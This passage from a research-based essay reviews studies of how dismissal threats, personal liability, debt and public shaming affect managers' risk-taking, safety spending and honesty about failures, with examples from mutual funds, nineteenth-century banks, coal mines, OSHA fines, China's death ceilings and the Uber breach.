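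Kempf and colleagues measured risk from the shares each fund held, because a fund's later returns also reflect surprises its manager did not choose. Safety researchers could similarly count inspections, staff on duty and overdue repairs instead of accidents. These counts would reveal a manager's choices years before a disaster did, and avoid blaming or crediting the manager for luck.

*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found that fund managers took less risk as their danger of dismissal rose, other things being equal, but that the worst performers, like the best, were still more likely than others to increase risk.

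### A lemonade stand with a threat attached

The threat of dismissal is randomly assigned only in laboratories. Ederer and Manso (2013) did something close to this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, using a simulated lemonade stand. Participants inherited a previous manager's product choices. They could make small adjustments to these, or move the stand to a new location and change the product completely in the hope of finding something better.

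InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* describes a study that compared three ways of paying people. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half of the profits from the last 10 rounds only. The third group could experiment in the first 10 rounds without losing pay if the experiments failed. They explored more than the other two groups and were more likely to discover a better strategy.

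Ederer and Manso also tested a threat of termination, in which poor profits could end a participant's session early. They found that this threat could undermine the incentive to explore, and that paying participants whose sessions ended early, the equivalent of a golden parachute, could reduce the damage. This fits the earlier finding that companies were more innovative when their managers had golden parachutes. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the threat itself makes the difference, because the experimenters controlled the threat.

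But moving a lemonade stand is a strategic risk. Participants couldn't save money by leaving the lemons unwashed, so the experiment doesn't show whether fear of termination would have led them to do so. If unwashed lemons rarely made anyone ill, that fear might well have, because termination depended on profits. A version with a hidden hazard would be simple to run, and could compare participants who lose their position for low profits with others who lose it for poisoning a customer.

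Evidence from real companies suggests that the threat of dismissal discourages innovation mainly where failure is common. Sheikh (2017), in *Threat of termination and firm innovation*, found no significant relationship between the two in low-tech companies. High-tech projects fail more often, and Sheikh argues that a greater threat of dismissal makes managers avoid worthwhile innovations. He therefore advises high-tech companies to be more tolerant of failed projects. A company that follows this advice would need to make clear that it will tolerate failed products but not skipped safety tests, particularly when the same team is responsible for both.

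### Bankers who could lose their own money

Personal liability threatens an executive's savings as well as the job. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, measured its effect using the wedding dates of bankers in nineteenth-century New England, who could lose their own money if their banks failed. Traditionally, a husband gained control of his wife's property when they married, so his creditors could claim it too. New state laws protected wives' property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Of two bankers with similar banks and equally rich wives, the one who married before the law changed would lose far more if his bank failed.

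The researchers found that between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married under the new laws, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital than other banks. They were also more likely to break lending rules and keep renewing bad loans, and they lost more capital and deposits in the long depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest among bankers with rich wives. Bankers who married under the new laws were probably younger too, but youth alone wouldn't explain why the wife's wealth mattered.

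This study provides better evidence about tail risk than the others because the depression exposed dangers that had built up in quieter years. It also provides evidence about honesty, since renewing a bad loan hides a loss. Bankers with more to lose did this less, although one might expect a heavier penalty to encourage concealment. This may be because their liability depended on the size of the loss, not on whether anyone blamed them. Hiding a bad loan only delayed what a banker owed and could increase it, whereas a modern executive who hides a near miss may escape the consequences altogether.

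The bankers' caution seems to have done the region little economic harm. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that counties gained investment when bankers' liability fell. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make executives liable, but a banker's liability for debts is much easier to define than an engineer's or chief executive's responsibility for an explosion.

Modern regulators have mostly tied personal liability to fault. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a rule breach in their area. Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime followed for the largest banks in July 2018. It made banks hold back part of senior executives' bonuses for years and allowed the regulator to disqualify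 executives. A broader Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024.

Most of the evidence on these regimes comes from asking bankers. In Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh's study of the Australian regime, people in the industry described clearer responsibilities and closer attention to risk. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the UK regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved.

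The survey answers are much weaker evidence than the New England study's count of lost deposits. Few banks would tell their regulator that its rules had made no difference, and managers who have spent months writing statements of responsibilities may sincerely believe that they now run a safer bank. Clearer responsibilities could well help, though, since a manager who knows she is responsible for a system is more likely to ask whether it works.

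A computer failure at the British bank TSB shows how the UK regime works in practice. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and for weeks many customers could not use online banking or had other problems. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. The computer failure was much closer to an industrial safety failure than a bad investment would be. Abarca's fine came five years after it and was less than 0.2% of the bank's.

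In July 2025 the UK Treasury began consulting on changes intended to halve the regime's burden on firms. Such changes could let researchers compare banks' behaviour before and after, using computer failures, overdue repairs and losses as well as opinions. Australia offered an earlier chance for comparison because Australia's regime covered the largest banks a year before the smaller ones. But a royal commission on misconduct in Australian finance held public hearings in 2018 and reported in February 2019, which gave bankers in both groups other reasons to be careful.

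## Do managers who are already failing gamble or cut safety?

Most executives in the studies of job insecurity could still hope to keep their jobs by playing safe. The theory of gambling for resurrection is about the minority who can't, and an average over all executives may not show how that minority behaves. Some researchers have therefore looked separately at people who are well behind.

### Fund managers who are far behind

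In *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2011) found that the fund managers with the best and worst results then increased risk the most, a roughly U-shaped relationship.

This can be reconciled with their other finding, that managers generally take less risk when their jobs are in more danger. A manager slightly behind their peers can probably keep the job by staying close to them, while one who is far behind will probably lose the job that way, and so turns from caution to gambling.

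The U was deeper among younger managers, who lose their jobs more easily after bad results. Chevalier and Ellison had found that young managers were more cautious on average, so the same managers may be the quickest to change their behaviour once they fall far behind. The U was shallower at funds with high fees, where finishing near the top attracts less extra money, and at large fund companies.

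Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that funds behind at midyear took more risk in the second half, but Busse (2001) found no such increase. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) found that, compared with funds in the middle at the end of June, leading funds reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points and trailing funds reduced theirs by 0.34. The researchers' model predicted caution among the leaders but not among the trailing funds, whose managers, they suggested, might have feared dismissal. Both reductions were small. For a fund with a volatility of 15% a year, 0.34 points is about a fortieth of the total.

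Part of the disagreement may come from treating all managers who are behind in June alike. Kempf and colleagues found that these managers' choices depend on whether keeping their job or earning a bonus matters more to them at the time. Javadekar (2016) found that the choices also depend on the managers' longer record. One bad half-year presumably threatens a manager who has had several poor years much more than it threatens a star. Javadekar attributes the stars' changes in risk mainly to the hope of attracting new money.

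### Companies near bankruptcy

Shareholders of an indebted company can have a motive to gamble much like a failing manager's, because lenders bear much of the loss if the gamble fails. When a company chooses riskier projects for this reason, economists call it risk-shifting. A manager who expects to lose their job if the company fails may want the same gamble.

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, used 40 years of data to test whether distressed companies gamble. Healthy companies usually postpone investment when markets are turbulent, because waiting a year may show whether they need a new factory. Distressed companies invested more in turbulent times. Those investments created less value, which suggests that the uncertainty itself attracted the companies.

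Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found the opposite among 184 oil and gas companies. An oil company can drill an exploratory well to look for a new field or a development well to get more out of a known one. In his sample, 26% of exploratory wells were unsuccessful, compared with 4% of development wells. American companies must report their spending on each, so Gilje could see how the mix changed as their debts grew.

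Companies with more debt spent a smaller share on exploration. For the most indebted quarter, the share was about a fifth below the average. Companies also cut back on exploration in the years before they went bankrupt, when the temptation to gamble should have been greatest.

This could have happened because companies that planned to take less risk felt free to borrow more. To rule that out, Gilje compared companies with similar debts when energy prices fell in 1998 and 2008. The companies had different mixes of oil and gas, so the price falls hurt some much more than others. The harder-hit companies reduced the risky share of their drilling relative to the rest.

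Eisdorfer measured when distressed companies invested, while Gilje measured what they invested in. A distressed company that built an ordinary factory during a turbulent year could therefore appear to be gambling in Eisdorfer's data. Gilje's data could make a company look cautious when it had avoided exploration only because any oil it found would come too late to pay next year's debts.

The companies' lenders may explain more of the difference. In Gilje's study, risk fell most among companies that owed money to banks, had to repay their debts soon, or had more and stricter financial covenants, which are conditions in a loan agreement, such as a limit on total debt. None of the covenants mentioned exploration, but breaking one gives the bank a chance to demand changes, so managers may avoid anything that could lead to a breach.

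*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) offers a way to reconcile the two results. It examines American industrial companies hit by hurricanes, which push a company towards bankruptcy whatever its managers had planned. Moderately distressed companies responded by investing in high-risk, low-value lines of business. Highly distressed ones didn't, because they had broken covenants and their creditors had gained enough control to stop them. An earlier version of the study also reports that the moderately distressed companies then failed at abnormally high rates.

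If this is right, the companies Gilje studied had much the same temptation as Eisdorfer's, but banks were watching them. This monitoring is less useful for safety because the bank's concern is its loan. It can see from the accounts that a borrower has started an expensive search for oil, but not how often someone checks the valves. It might even welcome a smaller maintenance budget, which leaves more cash to repay the loan.

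Gilje's measure of risk is also about dry wells, which cost shareholders money, and a company can drill unsafely even when a well is almost certain to produce oil. The companies he studied took less strategic risk, but the study doesn't show whether they took less tail risk.

### Fourth down

Researchers can observe individual risky choices in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If the first three fail, it usually kicks the ball away or tries to kick it over the crossbar for three points. It can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards on the fourth. If that fails, the opponents take over where the play ended, often within easy reach of scoring.

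*The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period* (Lehman, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) examined 22,603 fourth-down decisions in 1,520 professional American football games from 2000 to 2005. Teams ran a play instead of kicking 10.6% of the time, and 46% of those attempts succeeded. They did so on 6% of fourth downs in the first quarter and 19% in the last.

Teams that were behind by a moderate amount became much more willing to gamble as time ran out. Lehman and colleagues' estimates imply that cutting a team's gap to a winning score from 14 points to seven would make it only 0.6 percentage points less likely to go for it on its next fourth down in the second quarter, but about 25 percentage points less likely in the last quarter.

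Teams that were very far behind did the reverse. A team trailing by 42 points in the last quarter would become about 25 percentage points more likely to go for it after scoring seven. Vanderbilt University's *Going for It* puts the turning point at about three touchdowns, though the estimates for the last quarter suggest it was closer to four.

Gambling theory explains the teams that were moderately behind well. A team ten points down with five minutes left will almost certainly lose if it keeps kicking the ball away, so it gives up little by risking a heavier defeat. Lehman and colleagues think the teams much further behind were protecting their reputations. A failed attempt can be embarrassing. Commentators talked for days about the New England Patriots' loss after they went for it deep in their own half with about two minutes left and failed.

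If the researchers are right, teams hold back because they fear that a bigger defeat would be more humiliating. But a team six touchdowns behind near the end has no reason to gamble, because no play can win the game. The coach may just want to finish without injuries. The estimates for teams 40 points behind also depend on very few games, since teams that were level or behind in the last quarter trailed by about 10 points on average.

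The comparison between football and business is strongest on deadlines. A manager who needs to reach a target by December may behave very differently in November than in March, and annual figures would not show this. Ranga Ramanujam, one of the football researchers, told Vanderbilt University that football and business are very different but similar enough in some respects for the results to be relevant.

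A team's owners usually want a losing coach to gamble late in the game, because losing by 20 points counts the same in the league table as losing by 10, but shareholders care whether a company loses $10 million or $60 million. A coach also can't gamble in secret, and the gamble doesn't endanger anyone outside the stadium.

### When a small defeat costs as much as a large one

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans examined leaders who suffer about equally whether they lose a war narrowly or badly.

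Goemans argues that the type of government determines what happens to a leader after a defeat in war. A democratic leader who suffers a modest defeat will probably lose office, but can expect to retire in peace. A dictator can suppress opponents and often survives a modest defeat. Leaders of countries in between, who shut many people out of power but can't fully suppress them, may face exile, prison or death as well as the loss of office after even a modest defeat. A disastrous defeat could hardly bring them anything worse, so they have a reason to fight on for a victory that would save them.

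Goemans's main evidence comes from the First World War. A government that learns it is doing badly would normally ask for less in return for peace, but Germany's leaders increased their demands when their prospects worsened. Goemans argues that they believed only large gains would protect them from their own population.

Suppose a leader can make peace now and accept a modest defeat, or fight on with a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of total defeat. If the leader would lose 100 from total defeat and nothing from victory, the expected loss from fighting on is 80. A leader who would also lose 100 from a modest defeat fights on, while one who would lose only 30 makes peace. The first leader would make peace if the penalty for a modest defeat fell below 80. Raising the penalty for total defeat above 125 would also work, but that penalty may already be as severe as possible.

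Few executives face anything like exile. A board can also replace a chief executive halfway through a gamble much more easily than a country can replace its leader in the middle of a war. Goemans's evidence is also limited, because there have been few large wars and countries with different kinds of government differ in many other ways.

But boards may treat small and large failures alike, as Lel's results for environmental penalties suggested. If managers expect to be dismissed both for admitting a problem and for letting it become a disaster, the threat of dismissal gives them no reason to admit it, and may give them a reason to wait and hope the disaster doesn't happen.

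### Gambling with safety

Suppose a refinery manager learns in November that a corroded pipe needs replacing. The repair would shut the plant for a month, and she would miss an annual target she must reach to keep her job. If she waits until January, she will lose her job only if the pipe bursts, and the chance of that is 5%. She might therefore wait even if she dislikes risk, and her accounts for the year will show no sign of the gamble.

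Indebted oil companies seem to hurry in a similar way. Using data on individual projects, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2017) found in *Drilling and Debt* that highly indebted companies completed projects early, especially before renegotiating their debts, even though this reduced long-run returns. The researchers think the companies wanted more finished assets to offer as collateral. These companies might look cautious if we only counted their exploratory wells. The study measured financial value, so we don't know whether the hurry caused accidents.

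Cornelli and colleagues studied the threat of dismissal more directly, using data on 957 American companies from 2002 to 2019. They estimated each chief executive's yearly risk of dismissal from circumstances that had preceded past dismissals, such as a volatile industry or a falling share price. The average risk was about 2%, and it was lower for chief executives who also chaired the board.

Companies whose chief executives were at higher risk of dismissal had lower environmental scores from Refinitiv, a financial data company that rates companies from 0 to 100. When this risk was 3 percentage points higher, the overall score was 1.1 points lower and the score for environmental innovation was 1.5 points lower. These differences equal about 3% and 7% of the average scores. The effect on the overall score was about two-fifths smaller when the researchers compared each company with itself in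 other years.

A company's direct greenhouse gas emissions come from things it controls, such as its own furnaces. Its indirect emissions come from the electricity it buys and from its suppliers and customers. Direct emissions relative to sales didn't measurably change with the risk of dismissal, but indirect emissions rose by about 4% with the same 3-point increase in that risk. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that chief executives at risk of dismissal save money by moving polluting work to other companies.

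A company under pressure could similarly hand dangerous maintenance to a cheap contractor, and its own injury figures might stay the same or even improve. Cornelli and colleagues' data don't cover injuries, and the plausible estimates for indirect emissions range widely, from under 1% to more than 8%. But a study of companies' direct emissions alone would have found no effect.

Many companies try to protect long-term goals by linking part of executives' pay to them. In about a third of the annual observations, the company had a pay clause tied to environmental, social or governance targets. Those companies generally had somewhat better environmental scores. But when the risk of dismissal rose by 3 points, the overall score fell about as much at companies with such a clause (about 1.2 points) as at those without one (1.1 points).

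The estimated fall in environmental innovation was twice as large at companies with the clauses, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the clauses made things worse. Cornelli and colleagues note that environmental clauses usually set targets for emissions or waste water, not for research. Another, simpler reason may be that a bonus for meeting next year's environmental target is worth little to a manager who expects to have left by then.

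More public attention didn't seem to help either. After nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in late 2015, the link between dismissal risk and lower overall scores stayed about the same, and the link with lower innovation scores roughly doubled, even though one might have expected investors to watch companies more closely.

Cornelli and colleagues think this happens because chief executives at risk of dismissal concentrate on the short term. They measured this focus by counting how many sentences in a company's calls with investors referred to the short term. When they held it fixed statistically, the estimated effect of dismissal risk on the overall score fell by about 90%, and the effect on innovation by about 40%.

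This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on the choice of method. Adding the measure of short-term talk to the main analysis hardly changed the effect of dismissal risk, and companies that talked more about the short term didn't have clearly better or worse scores.

These executives were also probably not gambling for resurrection. A 3-point increase raises the average chief executive's risk of dismissal from 2% to 5%, which still leaves a 95% chance of staying. By contrast, the refinery manager was certain to lose her job if she did the right thing. The typical executive in Cornelli and colleagues' study is more like the managers in Holmström's model, who neglect things the board can't see in order to look better this year. If so, the threat of dismissal might weaken safety long before managers become desperate.

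### Fear of dismissal or lack of money?

Cornelli and colleagues measured risk partly by poor share returns, so the chief executives they classed as most at risk often ran companies that were doing badly. A company in trouble may cut environmental research because it can't afford it, even if its chief executive feels safe.

The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for each company's share returns, size and estimated chance of bankruptcy. After that, much of the remaining difference in predicted risk came from volatile share prices and industry-wide slumps. Even a secure chief executive might postpone long-term projects in those conditions.

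Environmental scores are also an indirect measure of safety, since a company can improve its score by writing a policy. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, measured worker injuries instead. They found that injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. Rates also rose when a company suddenly had less cash coming in and fell when it had more.

This is some of the best evidence that companies under financial pressure cut safety. Injuries are much more common than disasters, so researchers can detect a change within a few years. Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, as BP's improving rate showed. But a company short of money could plausibly neglect both guardrails and pipes.

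Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Cutting safety may therefore hurt even shareholders, and companies may do it because they can't raise the money to avoid it. Injuries fell when companies had more cash, which fits this explanation. But executives' fear of losing their jobs could also explain the fall, because extra cash makes a chief executive's job more secure.

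Companies may neglect their customers' safety for the same reasons. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall products and tended to have more serious recalls.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of product safety because a company can have many defects and announce few of them. The earlier evidence on recalls suggests that executives at struggling companies have reason to keep quiet about defects to protect their jobs. If they did, indebted companies would have even more dangerous products than their recalls suggest. A struggling company may also be recalling a product it designed years earlier, when its finances were healthy.

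In all of these companies, several people could have had a reason to spend less on safety. A finance director might have had no money for new equipment, shareholders protected by limited liability might have preferred to take the risk, and a chief executive might have needed one good year to keep the job. Any of these reasons could lead to a cancelled inspection, and the company's records would rarely show which one did.

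What punishment could achieve depends on why a failing company neglects safety. If the company has run out of money, a heavier personal penalty won't pay for the repairs, although it might persuade an executive to shut the plant. If the chief executive is trying to keep their job until the end of the year, the threat of dismissal for poor results is part of the cause, and a separate penalty for neglecting safety might counteract it.

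Researchers could learn more from companies with plenty of cash and a chief executive whose job is in danger. They could use Cziraki and Xu's method of following executives as their contracts run down, because a contract's expiry date doesn't depend on this year's cash. By looking at injury records or overdue repairs instead of share prices, they could test whether executives neglect safety as they become easier to dismiss.

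## Does public blame make firms safer, or lead managers to hide failures?

A manager who fears public blame may try harder to prevent failures or to hide them. Blame can come faster than dismissal because a reporter or regulator who learns of a failure can publicise it without waiting for a board to act. Companies that expect blame also have a reason to misreport injuries and overdue repairs, and records of these help researchers only if they are honest.

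### Press releases about fines

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects American workplaces, began sending press releases about the worst offenders to local newspapers and trade publications. Its director at the time called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA's offices were supposed to issue a release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

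Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise it. Johnson compared later inspection results at nearby workplaces in the same industry, where managers had probably seen any coverage. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, tests for a sudden change in results at a cutoff.

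The method fails if companies can choose which side of the cutoff their fines land on. If good lawyers could bargain a fine down to $39,900, the workplaces just below the cutoff would be the ones with good lawyers. But OSHA never announced the cutoff, and in a 2017 draft Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines just below it.

OSHA's offices only loosely followed the rule of issuing a press release when a fine exceeded a threshold. A fine just above the threshold, rather than just below it, raised the chance of a release by 24 percentage points, according to the appendix to Johnson's published article. Later inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres also found an average of 0.40 fewer violations when the fine was just above the threshold. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73% fall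 from the average of 2.3 without a release.

The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall in violations of anywhere from about a fifth to 100%. But the effect lasted for all three years that Johnson tracked it. It weakened with distance, though a release still prevented about 0.7 violations per inspection among workplaces within 50 kilometres.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. In the 2017 draft, the number was 40 or more, counting only the benefit to inspected workplaces within 5 kilometres, and even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

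Fewer violations don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, so the draft also counted inspections that OSHA opened because a worker had died or at least three had gone to hospital. Employers can't easily hide such events. When a workplace's fine was just above the threshold, its neighbours had 47% fewer of these inspections over the next three years. The figure is too large to take literally. Since only about a quarter of those fines led to an extra press release, each release would have had to prevent more serious accidents than the neighbours were having. These accidents are rare, so a few can change the estimate a lot.

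The neighbours may have responded because they feared the same publicity, or because the press release reminded them that OSHA existed. Johnson tested one version of the second explanation, that managers were learning which rules OSHA cared about. If they were, they should have improved most on the rules mentioned in the release, but they improved just as much on the others, with violations falling by about 0.22 in each case.

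Where unions were strong, a press release about one workplace prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection at others within 10 kilometres, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where unions were weak. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers leverage, which unions help them use. Customers can apply pressure too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Publicity seems to work mainly when it informs people who can put pressure on the company.

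### Repeating what was already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to tell investors within four business days if an inspector issued an imminent danger order, which signals an especially serious hazard.

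The Mine Safety and Health Administration had posted inspection results online since 2000, usually within a day, but few people looked at them. In 2015 the agency's website was the 54,506th most visited in the United States, and working out which company owned which mine took some effort.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, working paper 2016, journal article 2017) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare mines whose owners had to make these reports with mines whose owners didn't. Suppose the injury rate falls from 1.6 to 1.3 at the first group of mines and from 1.5 to 1.4 at the second. If the first group's rate would also have fallen by 0.1 without the law, the law's estimated effect is the remaining fall of 0.2.

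After the law took effect, mines covered by it had 11% fewer safety citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer injuries than the comparison suggests they would have had without it. The injury figure includes only injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work for at least a week, because mines are less likely to omit these from their records.

Companies with listed shares and private companies responded alike to an earlier disaster in 2006, which provoked similar public anger and a new law that covered all mines. This makes it less likely that anger after the later disaster affected listed companies more, which would have made the later law look more effective than it was. Minor citations also fell. They would have risen if inspectors had gone easy on companies that now had to publish serious citations by recording those citations as minor.

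Before the law, share prices didn't measurably react to an imminent danger order that appeared only on the government website. Once companies also reported the orders to investors, prices fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market over five trading days. A company's share price fell by about 2% after its first such report and about 0.5% after later ones, although these estimates are rough. Mutual funds also sold shares, particularly funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible.

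Coal mines covered by the law produced about 7% less coal per hour of work, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This drop makes it more plausible that safety really improved, since a mine that only hid its injuries would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

Fear of public blame may not explain all of the improvement in safety. Senior managers have to certify their company's financial reports, so some may have looked closely at their mines' safety records for the first time. Neither OSHA nor Congress was naming individual executives. A manager whose career depended on the safety figures would have more reason both to make the mines safer and to tamper with the figures.

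### China's death ceilings

In 2004 the Chinese government set each province a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year, with separate limits for categories such as coal mining, fires and road accidents. Officials whose province exceeded its "death ceiling" would find promotion harder. The provinces supplied the death counts, and the *People's Daily* published them alongside the ceilings.

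Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, doubted that the fall was entirely real. They divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a province with 1,300 reported deaths and a ceiling of 1,300 scores exactly 1. If officials reported honestly, about as many provinces should score slightly above 1 as slightly below.

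For total deaths, the researchers' test found a gap of −2.72 between how common results were just above the ceiling and just below it, more than four times the estimate's standard error. This test usually measures the gap in logarithms. If it does here, results just above the ceiling were only about a fifteenth as common as results just below. Johnson had used the same test on OSHA's fines and hoped to find no gap, because one would have meant that someone was adjusting the fines.

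The gap appeared in every category at the end of the year. After nine months it appeared only in coal, where many provinces had already nearly reached their annual limit. It was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to reclassify or hide. One method of lowering the count of road deaths, according to a Chinese newspaper report that Fisman and Wang cite, used a rule that classed a death more than seven days after an accident as natural. So officials near their ceiling had an incentive to keep badly injured people alive for a week.

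But a province could also stay under its ceiling by preventing deaths. An official whose province had recorded 1,290 deaths by mid-December, against a ceiling of 1,300, might close the most dangerous mines until January, and the final figure would look just like a manipulated one. Fisman and Wang had no reliable data on safety spending or industrial output, so they couldn't tell how much of the decline was real.

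However, officials are unlikely to hit a figure precisely by honest means, because the number of deaths varies by chance. In a province that averages 325 deaths a quarter, luck alone would typically move the quarterly figure up or down by about 18. Officials who relied on safety measures to finish the year just below 1,300 would often finish just above it. They could close a mine in the last week of December, but nearly 80% of the deaths were on roads, which they could not all close.

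Some provinces went further and refused to promote city officials who missed their local targets. The rule reduced the chance of exceeding a ceiling by about 10 percentage points, from an average of 19%, among provinces that introduced it during the study. This result is only weakly significant, and the estimated effect on the number of deaths relative to the ceiling was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The rule mostly seems to have moved provinces from just above the ceiling to just below it. City officials may have made their roads and factories safer, but Fisman and Wang point out that the rule also gave city and provincial officials a shared interest in a low figure, which would make it easier for them to falsify it together.

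Officials also had a reason not to report too few deaths, because a low figure led to a lower ceiling the following year. In the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said he had expected deaths to be harder to manipulate than most measures, since "there is a body count". If officials could adjust the number of deaths, a company could presumably adjust its number of near misses, in which nobody dies.

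### Bad news in companies

Executives also control much of what outsiders learn about their companies. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, used share prices to look for signs that managers delay bad news. If managers let good news leak out but hold back bad news, investors will already know most of the good news when the company announces it, and the share price will barely move. Bad news will surprise them and move the price more. The researchers examined announcements about dividends and expected profits, and found that prices fell more after bad news than they rose after good news.

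This is indirect evidence, since investors might react more strongly to bad news even when it arrives promptly. The pattern also seemed to disappear after 2000, when a US rule required companies to tell all investors important news at the same time. Terry College of Business' *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* reports that the disappearance puzzled the accounting researcher John Campbell, because a chief executive can comply by telling nobody.

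*Do Career Concerns Affect the Delay of Bad News Disclosure?* (2018), by Campbell, Baginski and two co-authors, examined whether managers delay disclosing bad news because they fear for their careers. An earlier version, which Campbell presented at Singapore Management University, found that managers still delayed bad news after the rule unless their contracts promised them a large enough payment if the company dismissed them. The payments had more effect on younger executives, who have more of their careers to lose, according to Terry College of Business' *The softer side of severance pay*.

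Severance pay should encourage a manager to disclose bad news only if it covers most of what the manager stands to lose. An executive who would lose $10 million in future pay and standing won't feel much safer with a promise of $1 million. *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?*, a later study, supports this. It found that severance pay did not prompt disclosure among the quarter of managers for whom dismissal would be most costly. The threat of dismissal should also deter these managers most strongly from taking risks, so a board that relies on a large stake in the job to keep a manager careful may hear about problems late.

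All of this concerns news about profits, which eventually comes out in the accounts, whereas a company could in principle hide a safety problem for good. Severance pay for the head of a company that has just killed someone would also be hard to defend in public, and would weaken the threat of punishment that was supposed to prevent the accident.

Executives can also falsify results instead of delaying them, and the evidence on whether this protects their jobs is mixed. Jiang, Magnan and colleagues found that companies that made their results look better than they were during a product crisis were less likely to lose their chief executive in the following year. But Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata studied a wider range of companies and found that executives who manipulated earnings were more likely to be forced out later (posted on a Harvard Law School forum by Small, 2012). Both results could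 be true if manipulation protects executives only until somebody notices. Or the executives who manipulated earnings may already have been in trouble, and their boards may have dismissed them for that instead.

Cyberattacks are closer to a safety failure, and outsiders often cannot detect them. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% when outsiders revealed one.

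Part of the difference may come from investors punishing firms for hiding attacks. But the researchers think managers mainly withheld the more serious attacks, which would have hurt the share price anyway. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. The data don't include attacks that nobody uncovered, so they can't show how often hiding succeeds.

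### Hospital wards that report more errors

Managers can only disclose what their staff tell them. Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and expected the best-led teams to make the fewest. Instead, she reported in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) that units whose nurses rated their manager and their working relationships highly had more recorded errors. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

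Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results spent time in the units and found that they differed greatly in how openly staff discussed errors. In some units, nurses expected a manager to blame them for mistakes and kept quiet about them.

Edmondson studied only eight units and couldn't count unreported errors, so some of the well-led teams may really have made more errors. But the finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to punish managers for bad safety figures. A hospital that dismissed the manager whose unit reported the most errors might lose its best one, and the others would learn to discourage reporting.

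OSHA's press releases avoided this problem because they were based on what inspectors found. If OSHA had instead publicised the workplaces that reported the most near misses, the figures at neighbouring workplaces might also have improved by 73%, with no change in safety.

### Prosecuting the cover-up

An executive can face a heavier penalty for hiding a failure than for the failure itself. In November 2016, hackers who had stolen records of about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers told the ride-hailing company about the theft. Ten days earlier, Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency investigating a previous breach at the company.

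Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had not taken any data. Uber did not tell the commission or the people whose data the hackers had taken.

Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, announced the breach a year later, in November 2017, and dismissed Sullivan. This fits the earlier evidence that new chief executives are more willing to announce product recalls.

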